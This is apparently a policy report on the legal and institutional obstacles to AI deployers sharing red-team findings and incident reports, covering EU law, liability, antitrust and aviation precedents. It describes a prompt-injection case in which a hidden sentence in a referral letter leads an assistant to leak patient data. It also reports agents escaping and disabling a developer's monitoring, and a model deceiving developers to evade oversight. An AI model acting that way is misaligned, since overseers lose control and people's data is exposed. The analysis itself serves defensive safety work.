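The tutoring company's lawyers might advise it to stay out of a pool. If it received a report about a flaw and did nothing, the report could count against it in court. A parent's lawyer might also obtain any report it sent. The bank's lawyers might add that competition law limits what rivals can tell each other, that the developer's terms forbid some kinds of testing, and that customers' data has to stay private. Some of these obstacles are much more serious than others, and several already have a remedy.

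### Who has to test under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make models and companies that make products, and calls both "providers". The bank would be the provider of its chat assistant because it puts the assistant into service under its own name. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, adds that a company that takes over someone else's system also becomes a provider if it rebrands it, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

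| Who | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | Since August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Also red-team the model, reduce serious risks and keep it secure | Same dates |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Test the finished system, manage its risks and document both | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
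| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, supervise the system and report risks | Same dates as for the system's provider |

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that an amendment postponed the dates for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late.

As described, none of the three products is clearly high-risk. The homework helper would probably become high-risk if schools used it to mark exams, and so would the bank's assistant if it decided who could have a loan. The bank already has to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, but the Act does not require it to red-team its assistant. For now, only the developers of the largest models have an explicit duty to red-team.

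The Act also requires organisations to share information up and down the supply chain, but not with other deployers of the same model. The developer has to tell the bank what the model can and cannot do, subject to trade secret protection. A deployer that finds a risk in a high-risk system will have to tell the system's provider and the authorities, but no rule requires the hospital group to tell the bank.

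The developer could pass reports along, since it knows who its customers are. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of models with systemic risk promise to assign four internal responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Deployers could ask in their contracts for the name of the person who owns a risk, and for a promise that this person will warn the model's other users.

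Following the code does not prove that a developer has obeyed the law. A company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the Parliament's briefing, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

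### When a flaw report becomes evidence

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Some American judges use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant was negligent if it failed to take a precaution and:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose a filter against hidden instructions costs $20,000 and a successful attack would cost the bank's customers $1 million. If the bank reasonably puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $10,000, which is less than the cost of the filter, so the bank can do without it. The bank then receives the hospital group's report, tries the attack it describes, and finds that it works. A reasonable estimate might now be 10 per cent, which makes the expected loss $100,000. The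 bank would be negligent if it still had no filter, and the report would be evidence of when the bank learned of the risk.

If 200 deployers in a pool each sent five such reports a year, the bank would receive about 19 a week, and any it left unread might come up in a later lawsuit. The pool could reduce this risk by sorting reports by severity and giving members a realistic deadline for responding to each level.

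Staying ignorant also carries legal risk. In 1932 Hand decided a case about two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, whose coal barges had sunk in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and missed the weather warnings that would have kept them in port. The court held the owner responsible, even though few tug companies supplied radios then. A bank that refused to join a cheap and reliable warning service might similarly be held responsible.

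Recent state lawsuits use both arguments. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, with claims that include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, published by OpenClassActions, reports that the state also relies on a consumer law under which a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Under that wording, OpenAI could not avoid a finding of wilfulness simply by showing that it had never looked for problems.

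On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

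*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general cites material from OpenAI itself, including its October disclosure that agents could disable the company's monitoring and a later research report on how capable models become harder to supervise. A lawyer who read this would probably advise clients to put less in writing.

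But the state also criticises OpenAI for what it did not disclose. The company told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

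The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but it could count many more violations, for instance by counting misled customers. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them, which is probably a greater threat to the company than the penalties.

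Published incidents can also help to bring in other defendants. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing press reports of incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

No court has yet ruled on these claims, and the California case is about a developer's own experiments, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen to a bank that ignored a warning about someone else's model. The case does show that a company's own findings can be used against it, and that withholding them creates a different legal risk.

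### Whether a shared test is a defence

The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, gives even less protection to companies that avoid finding out. It treats software, including AI, as a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money they lose. A pupil injured by the homework helper could therefore claim under the directive, but a customer who lost money because the bank's assistant froze a card would have to use another law.

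This liability does not depend on fault, so the company cannot defend itself by showing that it tested carefully or relied on somebody else's careful test. In most countries, it can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the product. The directive judges this by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not by what the company knew. A flaw report that anyone in the industry could have read would weaken the tutoring company's defence, whether or not it had joined the pool. The effect of a report that only a closed group could see is less certain.

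If an injured person presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The EU withdrew a separate planned directive that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed an Italian member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left, including who is responsible when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing the rules back.

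A shared test is more useful in a negligence case, where it is some evidence that the company took reasonable care, provided the test covered the release and set-up the company used. It would help much less if the company had since received a report that contradicted it.

Legislators could make it safer to rely on shared testing. Since 2018 Ohio has offered companies a defence in data-breach suits if their security programme follows a recognised framework. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence against the state if it discovered its own violation through testing, including red-teaming, though the law prohibits only a narrow range of conduct. If deployers had a similar defence for joining a pool and answering serious reports on time, the tutoring company would have a good reason to read those reports. The rule would need to require a substantive response, so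 that members could not qualify just by acknowledging each email.

### What competitors may tell each other

American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The hospital group and the bank hardly compete, so they face little legal risk. Two banks could also tell each other about a sentence that hijacks their assistants, because this would be unlikely to raise prices. Their risk would be greater if they used the same meeting to discuss fees or launch dates, or agreed to stop buying from one developer.

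In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. In 2023 the agencies withdrew separate guidance for health care that had described a safe way to exchange data, in which a third party combined figures that were more than three months old and came from at least five firms. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update. The withdrawals did not change the underlying law, but they left cautious lawyers with less official guidance to rely on.

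The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers the clearest protection. It lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for security purposes, exempts these exchanges from antitrust law and shields companies from some lawsuits over them. An indicator can describe a security vulnerability, which would probably include the hospital group's hidden sentence, since it defeats a control on who sees patients' records. The Act would not obviously cover a report that the model gives bad advice about drug doses or replies badly to a distressed child, since these safety flaws do not involve anyone breaking into a system.

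The Act may also expire on 11 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026), and it has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Congress renews the protections for only a few months at a time, so a company can hardly rely on them to build a permanent exchange.

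A White House task force met on 12 November to discuss how operators in banking, energy and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. According to EconoTimes, the task force considered possible approaches, but no new protection has resulted so far.

Most of the public argument is about the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption so that they can jointly slow down the development of AI. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). An agreement to slow down limits what customers can buy, so it is much closer than an exchange of flaw reports to what competition law exists to prevent. A private suit filed in September already accuses several developers of making such an agreement, according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an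 analysis written by ChatGPT.

Few specialists want a new antitrust exemption, even for a coordinated slowdown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts on its panel thought existing law could distinguish real safety work from a cartel, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

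Several panel members recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2014 it issued one to a security company for a platform on which businesses would exchange information about cyberattacks. A pool of banks could request one too, and would have to write down what its members may and may not discuss. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that companies have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the argument over a waiver. Others prefer legislation. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

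### Terms that restrict testing and publication

A bank's contract with a model's developer may forbid the bank from red-teaming the model. Developers' terms commonly ban attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which red-teaming involves. The developer can suspend the account of anyone who tries, so a bank could lose its customer service assistant as well as being unable to finish the test.

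Other software companies have restricted publication more directly. In the early 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published tests in which Oracle's database did badly, and Oracle then began forbidding customers to publish such results without permission. Many database companies copied the clause. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using a similar one, after the state's attorney general argued that it misled customers about their rights.

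In 2024, Longpre and colleagues, who later built FLARE-AI, proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Developers would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, with an independent body such as a university deciding who qualified, so that a developer could not simply exclude its critics.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission. They may delay publication of the findings for no more than 30 business days, unless publishing would seriously increase the risk. These promises protect people who study systemic risks, so a bank testing its own card-freezing tool would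 probably need its own contract clause.

Since 2022, American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people with hacking for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind private companies, and it is less clear how it applies to someone who tests whether a model gives children harmful advice.

An evaluator such as METR may find a flaw that matters to every deployer but be barred by a non-disclosure agreement from telling them. Buyers could ask for an exception that lets evaluators warn deployers about serious flaws after a fixed time, even if the details stay secret. The bank could ask for the same right to warn other deployers when it signs its own contract. A single bank might not get it, but 200 deployers negotiating together would have a better chance, provided they took advice about competition law first.

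### Secrets on three sides

The hospital group cannot send the bank a real patient's discharge letter. American health privacy law allows a hospital to share a record after removing 18 types of identifier, such as names and dates, but free text may still identify the patient. A safer method is to rewrite the letter around an invented patient and check that the trick still works. The bank might be just as protective of its system prompt, since a rival could use it to learn how the assistant works and a thief could use it to plan an attack.

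Outside evaluators and developers also hide things from each other, for good reasons. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this problem a precise form. Let *P*ᴍ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*ᴇ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*ᴇ and *R*ᴍ be the same things the other way round. There is a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

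*P*ᴍ ∩ *R*ᴇ ≠ ∅ and *P*ᴇ ∩ *R*ᴍ ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer wants to keep from almost everyone. The developer may want to see the test questions to check the marking, while the evaluator wants to keep them secret so that no one can train on them. The information each side wants also includes assurances, such as proof that the other side has not looked at confidential material.

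The evaluator is usually in the weaker position, because when it tests through the developer's API, every question passes through the developer's computers. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, used only their "semi-private" questions on OpenAI's o3 and held back the fully secret ones. Questions about hacking or weapons may be dangerous as well as valuable. Bucknall and colleagues find that existing arrangements rarely consider the evaluator's privacy, and argue that people cannot fully trust the results without it.

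The evaluator also needs to know which model it tested, because a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more permissive one. The paper suggests giving each version an arbitrary identification number. The evaluator could then tell whether two versions were the same without learning how either worked, although someone would still have to check that the developer used the numbers honestly.

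For stronger guarantees, Bucknall and colleagues look to special hardware and cryptography. One kind of hardware is the secure enclave, a part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. A test could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
2. The processor produces a signed description of the program it will run, and both sides check it before they release their keys.
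3. The program puts the questions to the model inside the enclave.
4. Only the result they agreed on comes out, such as a score and the model's identification number.

Both sides have to trust the processor's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than red-teaming, because a red team needs to read the replies to decide what to try next and may not know in advance what result it wants.

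Cryptography could prove which model gave the answers. The developer would publish a short mathematical fingerprint of the weights, then attach to each answer a proof that it came from a model with that fingerprint. The proof would reveal nothing else about the weights, but producing it takes far more computation than running the model. For most deployers, a contract and a trustworthy intermediary will be cheaper.

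### Sharing a warning without sharing the attack

Some reports would be dangerous even if they contained no one's secrets. Suppose the pool sends a working attack to 200 deployers, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it before the developer fixes the flaw. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

With ten recipients it would be about 5 per cent. The pool should therefore tell the developer first and give most members only what they need to protect themselves, such as the type of document involved and a filter that blocks the attack.

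An intermediary could go further and keep the details of the attack to itself. It would run the attack on a test account at each member and report the result, for example telling a bank that its assistant had failed three times out of five. The bank would learn more from this than from a written warning. Holding the details would make the intermediary an attractive target, so it would need better security than most of its members.

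The intermediary could also remove the name of whoever reported the flaw. This works well for a general trick, but details of an unusual product can still identify the reporter. If only one bank has an assistant that can freeze cards, a report of an assistant freezing the wrong card would reveal which bank it came from.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

Even with anonymity, a court can demand a company's own copy of a report. Many companies try to prevent this by having lawyers commission their tests, since American law often protects material prepared for legal advice or a lawsuit. But this protection is unreliable. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach, although a law firm had directed the work. A company can also lose the protection by showing the report to outsiders, which discourages companies from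 pooling their reports.

American hospitals have a better arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets a hospital send its analysis of a mistake to a registered patient safety organisation. The analysis is then privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain it or use it in court. The organisation studies reports from many hospitals and tells its members what it has learned. The privilege does not cover the medical records or the facts of the case, so an injured patient can still sue.

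Hospitals and patients have fought over which records the law protects. Courts in Kentucky and Florida have refused to protect reports that state law already required or gave patients a right to see. The federal health department takes a similar view of records that a hospital has to keep for some other purpose. Even so, the department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59 per cent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. Hospitals also told the inspector general that they were unsure how far the legal protection reached. Their approval of the arrangement is weaker evidence than proof that it makes patients safer would be.

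An AI version of the privilege could protect the hospital group's analysis of the referral-letter trick while leaving its logs, system prompt and test dates available to a court. The law would also have to stop companies from using the privilege to hide a danger, for example by withdrawing protection from a member that neither fixes a serious flaw nor warns its users within 90 days of learning about it.

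Legislators could instead allow the information to be disclosed but limit how people use it. The 2015 cybersecurity law does this in part, by barring governments from regulating companies' lawful activities on the basis of indicators those companies send them. Such a rule would ease the bank's worries about its regulator, but not about lawsuits from its customers. Whether a pool's reports should also trigger mandatory incident reporting is a separate question, but the answer will affect how frank members are.

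### Whether the law is the real obstacle

Critics suspect that companies blame the law for choices they make for commercial reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The FTC chair has also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

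The critics have a good case that competition law does not explain why deployers share so little safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's members are direct rivals, yet they have exchanged information about vulnerabilities since 2025 under the existing rules. Deployers in different industries face far less risk under those rules but have not built anything comparable. Competition law also can't explain why so many published model cards don't describe how the model was tested.

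Fear of liability is harder to dismiss, because California is using OpenAI's disclosures against the company. But this fear is difficult to separate from commercial motives. Lawsuits drive away customers as well as leading to damages, and a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing flaw would give the same legal reasons as one that feared liability.

The 2015 law's two lapses might make it possible to test this, because they removed some of the legal protection for a while and left the commercial incentives much as they were. If companies shared noticeably less during those weeks, the law probably matters to them, but if they carried on as before, more protection may not achieve much. A short lapse might show little, since companies could have expected Congress to restore the law, but it would still be better evidence than what companies say about their own motives.

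The contractual restrictions are easier to remove. A developer can change its own terms of service to let customers red-team its model and warn each other about what they find, without action by Congress or a court.

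## Bodies that already share flaws and incidents

If developers let their customers warn each other, the hospital group would still need somewhere to send its warning. Several bodies already collect information of this kind, though for different purposes. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, distinguished three activities that people often confuse:

- Information sharing is a continuing and usually voluntary exchange of knowledge that might prevent harm.
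- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an event and recovering from it.

The referral-letter trick could involve all three. When the hospital group tells the bank about the hidden sentence, it is sharing information. If the trick leaks a real patient's details, telling a regulator is incident reporting, and switching the assistant off is incident response.

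The Forum thinks near misses and minor failures should be reported through voluntary channels, because requiring reports of them could produce so many that serious cases get overlooked. If a red team found a flaw before it hurt anyone, other deployers would therefore learn about it only if somebody chose to share it.

### The developers' exchange

The Forum's own exchange grew out of informal briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on how people misused its models, the Forum helped to alert researchers at the other member firms, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The formal agreement that the members signed in March 2025 covers three kinds of information:

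- Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, and poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The hidden sentence is an input designed to mislead a model, so it resembles the first kind. But the agreement is meant for major risks to national security and public safety, and a leak from one patient's record might seem too small to share.

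Members may use what they learn only for nine safety and security purposes, including testing a model, strengthening its safeguards, planning for incidents and fixing weaknesses in their own systems. The published list does not include warning customers. If Google learned of a jailbreak from Microsoft and fixed its own model, every company using that model would be safer, but those companies might not know they had been at risk.

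The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged details of security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gives no figures for how many reports the six member companies sent, how many led to a fix or how long the fixes took, so outsiders cannot tell how often the companies exchange information.

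Other frontier AI companies are next to join, through a pilot, and the Forum hopes to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Ordinary deployers are still not included, and the Forum has not announced a plan to include them, though it could send them a description of a risk and a filter without revealing the attack.

The Forum's executive director told Congress in June that lawmakers should strengthen existing channels before creating new ones (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He argues that trusted relationships will produce results faster than new institutions, and that the Forum complements the sharing centres that banks, hospitals and other industries already run. This is plausible, but the head of an existing channel could be expected to recommend it. The argument would be more convincing if the Forum had a routine connection to those centres.

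### Public databases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which anyone can read. The OECD has its own AI incident monitor. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, operates a more private service, AI Incident Sharing. The AI Vulnerability Database, run by another non-profit, records flaws even when they have not harmed anyone.

| Collection | Who submits | Who checks | Does an entry name the foundation model? |
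|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a public source | Human editors | Only if the source does |
| OECD monitor | Mostly software that scans the news | Mostly software | Only if the news coverage does |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | MITRE | It may, but members see an anonymised version |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Anyone | Volunteer editors | Usually, because the form asks what is affected |

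In September 2024 the AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 articles and other documents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026 its numbering had reached 1,618. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, about 49 a month. The OECD's monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025 (Anti-Corruption Report, *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*). The difference reflects how the two collections work at least as much as how often AI goes wrong.

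Neither figure can be used as a failure rate. Atherton explains that one cluster of incidents, from Kosovo, appeared because he chose to search for older reports from there. The largest group of the 148 was 27 scams and impersonations, while 11 involved AI agents, cybersecurity or misuse of business systems. A deployer that used these proportions to estimate its own risks would give too much weight to scams such as fake celebrity endorsements.

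Individual entries are more useful. One describes a petition to a Brazilian labour court that contained a hidden instruction meant to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu, essentially the same trick as in the referral letter. Another reports that Meta's AI support bot let people take over well-known Instagram accounts, and it would be useful to any bank whose assistant can change an account. Both titles include the product's name but not the underlying model's, so a reader would have to investigate further to learn whether the same model was involved.

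*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors not to guess a developer's name from a system's style or popularity. The database records public allegations and does not decide whether they are true. These rules are sensible for a public archive, but they limit what it can show about shared models. Editors can mark one incident as a "variant" of another if the same system caused similar harm for similar reasons. If the system in either case is unknown, they normally have to use a weaker link. So if the same model failed in the same way at ten deployers, the database might show ten loosely related events.

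A red team's finding would not normally count as an incident. Atherton and McGregor require actual harm or a credible near miss, and call a vulnerability without either an "issue". They presume that errors confined to testing do not qualify. The hospital group's finding would become an incident only if the hidden sentence reached a real letter and caused harm, or nearly did.

MITRE has built something closer to what deployers need, a service that gives trusted members anonymised reports of incidents in working AI systems (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024). An organisation that submits a report may become a member and see other people's reports (IT Brew, *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative*, 2024). This resembles New York's rule for shared hiring audits, which requires users to contribute eventually. HCA Healthcare, which owns hospitals,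 and the banks JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup have already worked together on AI security as partners in the original project.

MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It accepts case studies from realistic red-teaming exercises as well as real attacks, so the referral-letter trick could go into ATLAS before it had harmed any patients. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and over 45 new attack techniques, and updates are now monthly. It does not report how many incidents companies have shared privately. That number would be better evidence that companies trust the service than the catalogue's growth, which could come mainly from MITRE's own research.

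McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, expected firms and governments to build linked collections of their own. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he writes that eight years later this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames fear of lawsuits for how little companies share. He thinks governments find it politically easier to collect security flaws, which look like the work of outside attackers, than harms for which a powerful company might have to pay. He advises governments to start with security incidents and broaden the scope later.

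Starting with security would help in a case like the hospital group's hidden sentence, but it would do little for a tutoring company whose homework helper gives a distressed child bad advice, because that case involves no attacker.

### Reports that the law requires

The EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, require some companies to report serious events.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
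|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule for models with systemic risk | The developer | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU rule for high-risk systems, once it applies | The system's provider, whom the deployer must alert | The national market surveillance authority | Normally 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases |
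| California's SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

All three rules set a high threshold. Under the EU's definition, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's rule covers four kinds of event:

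- stolen or altered model weights that lead to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

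Under these definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report most of the times it lost control of agents in testing. The referral-letter trick would fall far below California's threshold even if it exposed hundreds of patients' data. In Europe, such a leak might count as a breach of fundamental rights, but the discharge-letter assistant is not clearly a high-risk system, and the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

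Even a report that qualifies might not reach other deployers. Neither law requires the authority to warn everyone who uses the same model. A European authority can order a company to withdraw a dangerous product, and users would notice the withdrawal. California exempts incident reports from public records requests and will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. If a report arrived just after one summary, the bank could wait almost a year to read a brief, general description of the incident. McGregor seems right that no infrastructure yet exists to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale.

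Officials and researchers also disagree about what an incident is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition as of July 2025. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as vulnerability, accident and hazard, and open a path towards federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

Supporters of a federal database think it could improve safety even for companies that never read it. One of them, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, argues that suppliers will fix more problems before selling a product if they know their customers will disclose failures. This would help deployers that cannot retrain a model themselves. But each report would have to name the supplier, and the hospital group might hesitate to name a company it relied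 on every day.

AI Incident Database slides for a government workshop in May 2026 point out that governments deploy a great deal of AI themselves. Most proposals rely on compulsory reports from developers, but a state that ran a hospital or a tax office could collect reports of incidents involving its own AI assistants without passing a law for private companies. It could then share those records as a useful starting point for everyone else.

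### Coordination in Washington

In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about vulnerabilities. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that one aim is to avoid duplicated work. Officials want to protect services including hospitals and banks, so this might be the body the hospital group needs.

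But the group deals with vulnerabilities that AI finds in software, not flaws in AI models. If a model finds that a records program lets anyone log in with an empty password, the program's maker can correct the code, and every customer can install the correction and check that the flaw is gone. The hidden sentence works because a model tends to follow instructions in the text it processes. There may be no single line of code to correct, the attack may work on only some attempts, and a retrained model may still follow a slightly different sentence.

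One product can have both kinds of problem. The hidden sentence can only make the assistant leak another patient's details if the assistant has access to them. If a faulty connector lets the assistant open every record in the hospital, the connector has an ordinary software vulnerability, and other hospitals that bought the connector should hear about the flaw.

In October President Trump announced a broader task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reports that it is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which normally works with those operators on security, has had no visible part in it. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its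 AI task force* (2026) think the task force could struggle without CISA. Hospitals and banks already have contacts at the agency, and a new body would have to build its own contacts with them.

Others want a fusion centre, where government and industry combine what they know about threats. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) bases her case on a dispute in June, when the US government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Access returned 18 days later. Hersman blames missing procedures and poor information sharing, which left officials and the company to improvise the rules. Any business that had built a product on Fable 5 would have wanted to hear about the jailbreak before it lost the model.

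Her main concern is that developers cannot see secret intelligence about people who want to misuse AI, particularly to make biological weapons. A fusion centre might help with that, but it would not help the bank much unless someone also had the job of turning secret or confidential material into warnings that ordinary companies could use.

### How aviation persuaded people to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and nearly crashed in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Two deployers that share a model are in much the same position as the two airlines were.

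The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA took over the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally does not punish someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or people with a recent violation on their record. The scheme has received about two million reports.

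Airlines also share data from ordinary flights. An aircraft's recorders can show, for instance, that it often comes in to land too fast at a particular airport. An FAA rule from 2001 keeps the agency from using this data for enforcement, except for crime or deliberate wrongdoing. Since 2007 MITRE has combined many airlines' data in a system called ASIAS, which lets an airline compare itself with the whole industry without seeing any single rival's figures. Colter and colleagues cite ASIAS as a model for sharing AI incidents.

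This second kind of sharing may be the more useful precedent, because a flight recorder collects data even when a pilot is too embarrassed to write a report. Deployers could have their software count how often a filter catches a hidden instruction and send only the totals to a neutral body. The bank might then see that such attacks had tripled in a month, even if no hospital had written a report. The totals would miss attacks that got past the filter, so they could not replace written reports.

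American airlines became much safer in the years that followed, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from sharing information. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of industry and government, reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Most of that fall came before ASIAS started. Airlines were also fitting better terrain warnings and retiring older aircraft, and there was no similar group of airlines without shared information to compare them with. The TWA crash is strong evidence that a missing warning can kill people, but the national figures are weaker evidence that any one system prevents deaths.

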